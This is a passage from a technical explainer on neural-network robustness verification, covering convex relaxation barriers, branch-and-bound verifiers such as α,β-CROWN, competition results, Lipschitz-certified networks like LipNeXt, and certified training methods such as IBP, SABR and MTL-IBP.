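A very small function shows what the triangle loses. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which is another way to write the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1. The sum inside the ReLU ranges from $-1$ to 1, so the top side of the triangle is $z \leq (x_2 - x_1 + 1)/2$, and

$$f \;\leq\; x_1 + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2} \;\leq\; 1.5.$$

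Interval arithmetic adds the two separate maxima and gets 2. The triangle's bound comes from the corner $(1, 1)$, where the ReLU's input is 0. The output there should also be 0, but the triangle allows 0.5.

Suppose a classifier's margin is $1.2 - f$ and the picture is the point $(0.5, 0.5)$. Within radius $\epsilon$, the true maximum of $f$ is $0.5 + \epsilon$, the triangle's bound is $0.5 + 2\epsilon$ and the interval bound is $0.5 + 3\epsilon$. The true radius is then 0.7, the triangle certifies 0.35, and intervals certify about 0.23. Better slopes can't help, because the ReLU enters this margin with a negative weight, so only the upper line matters, and there is only one upper line to choose.

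In a deep network, such losses occur at every unstable neuron. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much of the gap between attacks and certificates comes from these losses. They showed that all the verifiers they knew of that use linear-program relaxations fit one framework, whether they solve the linear program itself or its dual (an equivalent problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound). None of these methods can beat the framework's optimal solution, so the researchers computed that optimum for a range of ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using more than 22 years of processor time.

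The optimum of the triangle relaxation was not much better than the bounds from the fast methods, and most of the gap to the accuracy under attack remained for both ordinarily and robustly trained networks. Salman and colleagues called this a barrier, because a better algorithm for the same relaxation can't remove its looseness. Their experiments don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from loose bounds and how much from weak attacks, since the true robust accuracy lies somewhere between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Exact verifiers later closed much of the gap on small networks, mostly by proving more inputs robust, which showed that the earlier bounds had been loose.

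### Relaxations beyond the barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex set for a ReLU if one considers only its input $t$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) obtains tighter bounds by considering the separate inputs that make up $t$. In the example above, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ is at most $x_2$ and also at most $1 - x_1$ everywhere on the unit square. The second inequality gives $f \leq x_1 + (1 - x_1) = 1$, which is exact. No triangle includes this inequality, because it depends on $x_1$ alone rather than on $x_2 - x_1$. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the verifier searches for those that the current solution violates and adds only them. On a standard set of test networks, a fast version of this method that works by substitution beat the strongest possible method limited to triangles.

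Some error remains even then. For an input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - x$ is always zero. Each ReLU has a single input, so the triangle is the best relaxation of each neuron alone, but the two triangles together still allow a value of 0.5 at $x = 0$. Only a constraint on both neurons at once removes the error, namely $h_1 - h_2 = x$, where $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints of this type for chosen groups of neurons. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, similarly uses cutting planes, extra linear inequalities that can involve neurons from different layers.

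*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is as hard as solving the original problem. Researchers therefore relax small parts of the network and use search for the rest.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier has to set each unstable neuron to either on ($t \geq 0$, so $z = t$) or off ($t \leq 0$, so $z = 0$). Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and a linear program finds the smallest margin in that region exactly.

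One way to organise the decisions is to hand them to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used one such variable $a$, equal to 0 or 1, for each unstable ReLU:

$$z \geq 0, \qquad z \geq t, \qquad z \leq u\,a, \qquad z \leq t - l\,(1 - a).$$

With $a = 1$ the last constraint becomes $z \leq t$, so $z$ must equal $t$. With $a = 0$ the third becomes $z \leq 0$, so $z$ must be zero. The encoding is therefore exact. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two constraints gives the top side of the triangle. The entire loss in the triangle relaxation therefore comes from allowing fractional values of $a$. At the corner $(1, 1)$ of the earlier example, $a = 0.5$ permits $z = 0.5$, while $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ both force $z$ to zero.

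Most of the leading verifiers use branch and bound instead, which lets them keep the fast relaxations. The verifier computes a lower bound for the whole problem, and if the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Neither case needs a triangle for that neuron, so the bounds improve. The verifier drops every case whose bound is positive and splits the others again. The search ends with a proof when no cases are left, or with a refutation when an attack or a fully split case produces a counterexample. For the function $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, one split is enough, because $f$ equals $x_2$ in one case and $x_1$ in the other, and neither exceeds 1.

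A case such as "this neuron is on" also restricts the inputs to those with $t \geq 0$, which backward substitution alone ignores. β-CROWN, another component of α,β-CROWN, includes this restriction with almost no extra computation. Suppose $g(x)$ is a linear lower bound on the margin. Where $t \geq 0$, subtracting $\beta t$ for some $\beta \geq 0$ cannot increase $g$, so the minimum of $g - \beta t$ over the whole ball is a sound bound for this case. A good $\beta$ can make this bound much higher than the minimum of $g$. For example, if $g = t$ and $t$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, then $\beta = 1$ raises the bound from $-1$ to 0. As with the slopes, gradient ascent finds good values of $\beta$, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

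If a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can split the ball instead of the neurons. For the two-neuron network at $\epsilon = 0.4$, interval arithmetic gives a bound of $-0.1$, which is too low for a certificate. Splitting the ball at $x_2 = 0$ raises the bound to 0.3 on each half and so certifies the input. Halving the range of every input of a CIFAR-10 image would create $2^{3072}$ pieces, so image verifiers split neurons instead.

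### Why the search can explode

With $k$ unstable neurons, branch and bound may have to examine $2^k$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the right on/off states, a linear program can confirm the violation in polynomial time. It is as hard as any problem in NP because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas.

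One of the competition's problem sets uses such an encoding. It starts from formulas in which every clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". For inputs that are 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The sum of such neurons, one per clause, is zero exactly when all the clauses are true. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. A second output can rule these out using $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. A program that could quickly decide whether any input makes both outputs zero could also quickly solve every formula of this type, and computer scientists widely believe that no such program exists.

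This result concerns the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven ranked tools solved all 100 of these encoded formulas, which had up to 100 variables. Verification has also become faster on the networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, which have 300 neurons each. The earliest runs on them took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds per property.

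### What verifiers solve in practice

The competition runs every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. The organisers allow up to six hours in total for most problem sets, and each set's proposer divides this time among its problems. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The following table gives the results of the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, on six of the sets that Kaulen and colleagues describe.

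| Problem set | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of text inputs | 4,000 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft turn advisories | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
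| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average, at most | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller but were much harder to verify, even at a radius of 1/255. This was after their designers had shrunk them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to bound. The designers had also removed the images that a simple linear relaxation could certify or an attack could break, so an average image would be easier to verify than the 75 unsolved cases suggest.

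Another set isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It mixes original networks with versions that a program called ReluSplitter has rewritten to compute the same functions with more unstable neurons. The winner solved 78% of the problems in this set in 2025. Each rewritten network is as robust as its original, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from how the network represents its function.

In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. This slightly overstates the field's progress, because almost a third of the problems came from the text-screening set, whose networks have only 4,000 parameters. On CIFAR-100, it proved 127 of 200 properties and refuted 33, compared with 100 and 29 the year before under the same time limit, although the images may have differed. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved only 56 fewer problems and gave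 no incorrect answers. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much the search contributes, because it runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a case into subcases. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties of the aircraft networks, while the three best tools proved all of them. On the CIFAR-100 networks it proved none, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, though the proposers of that set had again removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

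A high score in this competition can include results that were not proved. In 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as true, far more than any other entry. When the organisers accepted counterexamples with a rounding tolerance of one part in a million, 19 of these reports were wrong. The reports probably came from NNV's statistical method for large networks, which offers only probabilistic guarantees.

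Exact verification still takes a lot of computation for the networks that researchers most want to certify. The first section described a CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 2/255, which had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 658 pictures undecided. Ladner and colleagues also tested a wider version, which has a higher ordinary accuracy of 85.37% but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%. For this version, 1,433 pictures timed out at 1,000 seconds each, and these time-outs alone amount to more than 16 days of computation. The share of pictures on which the wider network is correct and robust could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. This range contains the narrower network's whole range, so the results don't show which network is more robust, and the wider network's lower certified accuracy may reflect only the difficulty of the search.

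The 2026 competition drew 60 problems from this network, the wider version and four similar ones, with an average time limit of six minutes. The selection favoured hard problems, and 18 of the 60 had already timed out at 1,000 seconds. The winner proved 27 properties, found 11 counterexamples and left 22 problems unsolved.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A different approach is to limit how fast the margin can change at all. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Kd$. If the margin has this property, an attacker who wants to bring it down to zero must move the input by at least the margin divided by $K$. The certified radius is therefore

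$$r = \frac{m(x)}{K}.$$

With more than two classes, the formula applies to the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score, and the certified radius is the smallest of the resulting radii. Certifying an input takes one ordinary forward pass, because $K$ depends only on the network.

The difficulty lies in finding a good $K$. The exact constant is hard to compute for a deep network, but the constants of successive layers multiply to give an upper bound. The constant of an affine layer is the norm of its weight matrix, which measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector, and for a ReLU the constant is 1. If distances are $\ell_\infty$ distances, the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Both layers of the two-neuron network, with weights

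$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

have norm 2, so $K = 4$ and the certified radius is $1.5/4 = 0.375$. This is the radius that interval arithmetic found, and the reason is the same: each layer assumes the worst about the layer before it. The true constant is 2.

In the $\ell_2$ norm, both matrices stretch vectors by at most $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is $K = 2$ and the radius is 0.75. This radius is exact because the nearest point where the margin reaches zero is $(0.25, 0)$, at a distance of 0.75. The product is not an overestimate here because $W_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. $W_1$ therefore stretches every vector by $\sqrt{2}$, including those it maps to the direction the second layer amplifies most.

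Most matrices don't behave like this. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each layer has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. Ten such pairs still change nothing, but the product is $4^{10}$, about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

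### Orthogonal layers and LipNeXt

Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid this loss by making the layers orthogonal, or nearly so. Every layer then has norm 1, and so does the product. These networks also need activation functions other than ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so erases part of the difference between two inputs. A common replacement sorts pairs of values. Another option is the absolute value, which changes only signs.

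Orthogonal weights are awkward to train because an ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to them, and the result is no longer orthogonal. Earlier designs compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step, for example as $(I - A)^{-1}(I + A)$, where $A$ is skew-symmetric (equal to minus its own transpose). These matrix inversions are slow in large layers, and most of these networks had fewer than 100 million parameters.

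Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, remove much of this cost by multiplying where ordinary training adds. They turn each gradient step into a small skew-symmetric matrix $A$ and multiply the weights by its matrix exponential,

$$\exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \dots,$$

which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions this multiplication is a rotation through a small angle. Large networks train with small steps, so the first three terms are usually enough. For a rotation of 0.03 radians, leaving out the others lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Over 10,000 such steps the error could reach 0.1%, and the certificates assume that there is none. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one after every pass over the data.

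An image network must also combine information from neighbouring positions. Transformers do this with attention, which has no straightforward Lipschitz bound, and most other image networks use convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after.

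Hu and colleagues certify $\ell_2$ radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the accuracies (in per cent) they report for LipNeXt and two earlier Lipschitz networks.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
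| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At equal size, LipNeXt improves on BRONet mainly at the larger radii. Making LipNeXt four times larger raises ordinary accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and training on additional generated images reverses it. The extra images help the older BRONet design almost as much. With the same 68 million parameters, its layers then reach 87.2% ordinary accuracy and 54.5% certified accuracy at 108/255. Much of the difference between the last two rows of the table therefore comes from the data.

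On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reaches 37.6% certified accuracy, or 40.7% with generated images, so LipNeXt is more than twenty times larger but gains only half a point over the best earlier result at this radius. Its advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, where a second LipNeXt, trained for that radius, reaches 41.0% ordinary and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. In tests on 400 of the classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times wider, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers beyond 64 did not help.

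These radii are small. An $\ell_2$ change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about two thirds of a brightness step, as does a change of 1 over a typical ImageNet input with 150,528 values. An $\ell_2$ certificate of radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't cover even the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1/255 that the competition uses for its vision transformers, and certified accuracies for the two norms can't be compared directly.

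Branch and bound can verify any network of moderate size without changing it, but may need minutes for a single image. A Lipschitz certificate takes only one forward pass, even for a network with two billion parameters, but the network must be built from layers that preserve distances. The accuracy of such networks on unperturbed ImageNet images is still far below that of unrestricted networks.

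## Certified training: making a network easier to certify

Apart from Lipschitz networks, every method so far tries to prove something about a finished network. Such proofs often fail even for networks that withstand attack. Melis and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on adversarial examples made by changing each value in CIFAR-10 images by up to 2/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.41%, but they could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Certified training makes proofs easier to find by including the bounds in the training loss.

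### The verified loss

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. If $m_i(x)$ is the correct class's score minus the score of class $i$, the cross-entropy is

$$J(x) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i(x)}\Big).$$

It falls whenever any $m_i$ rises. Robust training would ideally minimise the worst-case loss, the largest value of $J$ in the ball around each training input, but computing this is as hard as exact verification. The verified loss replaces each $m_i$ with a provable lower bound $L_i$ on its value throughout the ball:

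$$J_{\text{ver}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-L_i}\Big).$$

No input in the ball has an $m_i$ below $L_i$, so none has a loss above $J_{\text{ver}}$. Adversarial training uses $J(x_{\text{adv}})$ instead, the loss at the point that an attack finds. This point lies in the ball, so its loss can't exceed the worst case. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, put the two approximations on either side of the true value:

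$$J(x_{\text{adv}}) \;\leq\; \max_{x' \in B(x, \epsilon)} J(x') \;\leq\; J_{\text{ver}}.$$

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how much these losses can differ. At radius 0.4 its smallest margin is 0.7, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.40. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $-0.1$ on the margin, so the verified loss is 0.74. An attack that stops early, at the input $(0.7, 0)$, finds a margin of 0.9 and a loss of 0.34.

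A verified loss below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, implies that every $L_i$ is positive, so the input is certified at the current weights. Training can reduce the verified loss either by making the network more robust or by making its bounds tighter.

### Why training needs a slow start

Minimising the verified loss at the full radius from the first step usually fails. The bound $L_i$ is roughly the margin at the centre of the ball minus the radius of the final interval, which is very large at the start of training. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most affine layers multiply the radius of a box by 10 to 100. Suppose each layer of a seven-layer network multiplies it by ten and each ReLU halves it. A radius of 8/255 then grows to about 4,900 in the scores, and the loss is also about 4,900 for any image.

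A network that gives all ten classes equal scores on every picture has a loss of only $\ln 10$, about 2.3. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss fastest by shrinking the weights until the output hardly depends on the picture. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and artificially widened the intervals before every ReLU. With enough widening, several versions of the experiment ended at a certified accuracy of 11.3% in all four runs. About that share of the test images show a 1, so these networks had probably learned to answer "1" every time.

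Gowal and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting with a radius of zero, where the verified loss equals the ordinary loss, and increasing it over hundreds of passes through the data. The network first learns to tell the classes apart and then adapts its weights as the boxes grow. They also mixed in the ordinary loss, with a weight $\kappa$ that falls from 1 to 0 during this ramp-up:

$$\kappa\, J(x) + (1 - \kappa)\, J_{\text{ver}}.$$

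Shi and colleagues later shortened the ramp-up by using special starting weights, a penalty on wide intervals and normalisation layers. Much of the later work dropped the mixing weight as unnecessary. This seems to have been a mistake, because Kaulen and colleagues got better networks from interval training when they restored the mixing weight and gave the ordinary loss more influence than before.

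### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations and found that tighter bounds trained worse networks. This is unexpected, because tighter bounds bring the verified loss closer to the worst-case loss. They measured tightness on a single, ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained small convolutional networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The two right-hand columns of the table give the resulting certified accuracy in per cent.

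| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact linear expressions for everything else. DeepZ uses the top side of the triangle as its upper line and a parallel line through zero as its lower one. CROWN-IBP finds the bounds for hidden neurons with interval arithmetic and calculates backwards only from the margin, so its cost grows in proportion to depth, whereas CROWN's grows with the square of depth. The full CROWN-IBP training method also shifts gradually from these bounds to plain interval bounds, and it often does better than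 IBP. The table shows the version without the shift.

Jovanović and colleagues show that a relaxation's looseness can't itself be an advantage in training. For example, hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so at any given weights it certifies every input that IBP certifies. This includes the weights at which IBP's certified accuracy is highest, so a perfect optimiser would reach at least that accuracy with hBox. In practice, training with hBox gives a certified accuracy 3.1 points lower than IBP on MNIST and 9 points lower on CIFAR-10, so gradient descent must be finding worse weights when it follows the tighter bounds.

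### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights, one of which is continuity. For example, suppose a network has a single neuron and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, where $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and $w$ is a trainable weight. For $w$ between $-1$ and 1, the true minimum is always 1. CROWN's usual rule gives the lower line a slope of 0 if $w \leq 0$, which yields the correct bound of 1. If $w$ is above 0, the rule switches to a slope of 1 and the bound becomes $w$, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as $w$ passes zero. At $w = 0.05$, following the gradient increases $w$, even though lowering $w$ by 0.05 would raise the bound from 0.05 to 1.

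hBox has jumps where a neuron becomes stable. If two identical neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$ are subtracted from each other, the result is always zero. While the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them as independent and gives a lower bound of $-1 - w$, which approaches $-2$ as $w$ approaches 1. At $w = 1$ both become stable, hBox recognises that they cancel, and the bound leaps to 0.

The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount $\delta$ along the gradient and studied the final bounds as a function of $\delta$. For IBP and hBox, the bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope $u/(u - l)$ for unstable neurons, where both $u$ and $l$ depend on the weights. Each layer therefore multiplies and adds fractions from the layer before, and the bounds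 become ratios of polynomials. With three affine layers of 100 neurons and ReLUs between them, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

IBP is the only relaxation in the table that is both continuous and insensitive. This fits the explanation, but the table alone is weak evidence because the five relaxations differ in many ways. Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps more directly by widening IBP's intervals, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumps as the interval's ends move. At one setting, versions with few jumps reached 81.8% certified accuracy on MNIST and versions with a thousand times as many reached 57.0%, although their bounds were about equally tight. The constant widening, which has no jumps but gives looser bounds, reached 80.0%. A few jumps therefore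 did less harm than a modest loss of tightness, but very many jumps did much more harm.

Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations by systematically changing the lines each one uses. Removing a jump usually made the bounds looser or created a jump elsewhere, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Another remedy leaves the relaxation alone and smooths the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at weights $\theta$ with its average over randomly shifted weights:

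$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[J_{\text{ver}}(\theta + \eta)\big].$$

The noise affects only the weights and only during training, whereas randomised smoothing adds noise to the inputs of a finished classifier. Balauca and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the averaged loss has no jumps and its local optima are less sharp. In the one-neuron example with $\sigma = 0.1$, about 31% of the shifted copies of $w = 0.05$ lie below zero and have the high bound of 1, so the averaged bound now rises towards that side. On a small convolutional network, noise with $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $5 \cdot 10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5 \cdot 10^{-4}$ made the loss almost flat.

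Balauca and colleagues first estimated the slope of the averaged loss using only loss values at 256 randomly shifted sets of weights. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the relaxation used in training no longer affected how well they could check the result. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ordinary gradient training gave a certified accuracy of 37.69% with IBP and 36.72% with CROWN. With this smoothing, IBP fell to 34.09% and CROWN rose to 38.95%. IBP got worse because the random estimates are a poor substitute for a gradient that already worked. But CROWN with smoothing also beat IBP without it, which supports the view that the shape of the loss was limiting CROWN's results. At 8/255, CROWN again beat IBP under smoothing, by 22.19% to 21.75%, but IBP with ordinary gradients remained well ahead at 25.72%.

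A simpler version averages the gradients at two shifted sets of weights, which only doubles the computation needed for training. It has less theory behind it, because an average of gradients can still miss a jump. In the one-neuron example, every gradient of the bound is either 0 or 1, depending on the side of the jump. Even so, on a five-layer network at 2/255, CROWN bounds with this smoothing gave a certified accuracy of 54.91%, compared with 53.81% for MTL-IBP, one of the strongest interval-based methods. CROWN without smoothing reached 53.16% on this network, and plain IBP only 45.36%. Loose bounds therefore do not always give better results, and smoothing added only 1.75 points here. Balauca and colleagues could not test the seven-layer network used for most record results, because CROWN's bounds require too much computation to use in training it.

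### What interval training does to the weights

Interval training also works because it raises the network's own tightness, the ratio from the section on interval bounds that is 1 when IBP is exact. (The tightness in the table above compares relaxations instead.) For linear networks, Mao and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, the extra loss from the boxes pushes the weights towards higher tightness. This lowers accuracy, sometimes unnecessarily. The next table gives Mao and colleagues' results for one four-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent.

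| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Tightness, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.2 | – | 0.001 | 69.3 | – | 0.007 |
| IBP-R | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.033 | 51.4 | 27.9 | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.182 | 48.2 | 31.2 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.803 | 42.2 | 31.0 | 0.977 |

IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty based on interval bounds. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it has the highest certified accuracy even though its tightness is only 0.033, because branch and bound can compensate for loose bounds after training. At 8/255, branch and bound can no longer compensate enough, and methods that force tight bounds do better.

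A network's architecture also affects how easily it can be certified. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, the share of training images they could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening the layers kept raising that share, but by less and less. This agrees with their calculation that depth loosens the bounds of an untrained network much faster than width does.

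### SABR and MTL-IBP

If full interval training restricts the weights more than necessary, one can use a smaller box. Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, runs an attack to find a bad point in the ball and propagates intervals only for a small box around it. The box has radius $\tau = \lambda\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and SABR moves its centre just far enough to fit the box inside the ball. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary interval training, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

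For the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, a perfect attack finds the point $(0.6, 0)$. SABR moves the centre to $(0.7, 0)$ and draws a box of radius 0.1, on which interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.5, much closer to the true minimum of 0.7 than the bound of $-0.1$ for the whole ball. If the attack had failed and ended at $(1.4, 0)$, however, the bound would be 1.7, which is higher than the true minimum, so SABR's loss is not a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss.

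Müller and colleagues proved that if a layer has more negative than positive inputs, as they observed in trained networks, halving the size of the box more than halves the average radius after the ReLU. Mao and colleagues found that the size of this box, rather than $\epsilon$, largely determines how tight the trained network's bounds become. At $\epsilon = 2/255$, reducing $\lambda$ improved both clean and certified accuracy until $\lambda$ reached about 0.4.

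MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines it as

$$J_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\, J(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, J_{\text{ver}}.$$

Increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 shifts the loss continuously from adversarial to interval training. The paper calls losses with this property expressive. Useful values of $\alpha$ can be very small, because the verified loss is large when the bounds are loose. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a verified loss of 30 adds only 0.3. Melis and colleagues tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a closely related method, which replaces the adversarial term with a comparison to an adversarially trained teacher network. As they reduced the weight, clean accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

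The mixed loss isn't sound either, since it can be lower than the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because they come from a verifier that uses sound bounds to check the trained network on each test input. However, training with an unsound loss can produce a network that the verifier can certify on only a few inputs.

### What it costs in accuracy

How much clean accuracy a network gives up for certified accuracy depends on settings such as $\kappa$, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. Most papers reported a single configuration for each method, so a comparison could reflect more careful tuning or a more favourable balance between the two accuracies. The benchmark library CTBench improved on this by implementing the methods in one code base and tuning each with a grid search, but it tuned them mostly for certified accuracy.

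Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They trained 300 configurations per method and test problem, using the standard seven-layer network, and certified the best with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The next table compares CTBench's CIFAR-10 results with configurations that Kaulen and colleagues chose from their fronts to match or beat those results. All figures are percentages.

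| Radius | Method | Clean, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Clean, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
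| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |

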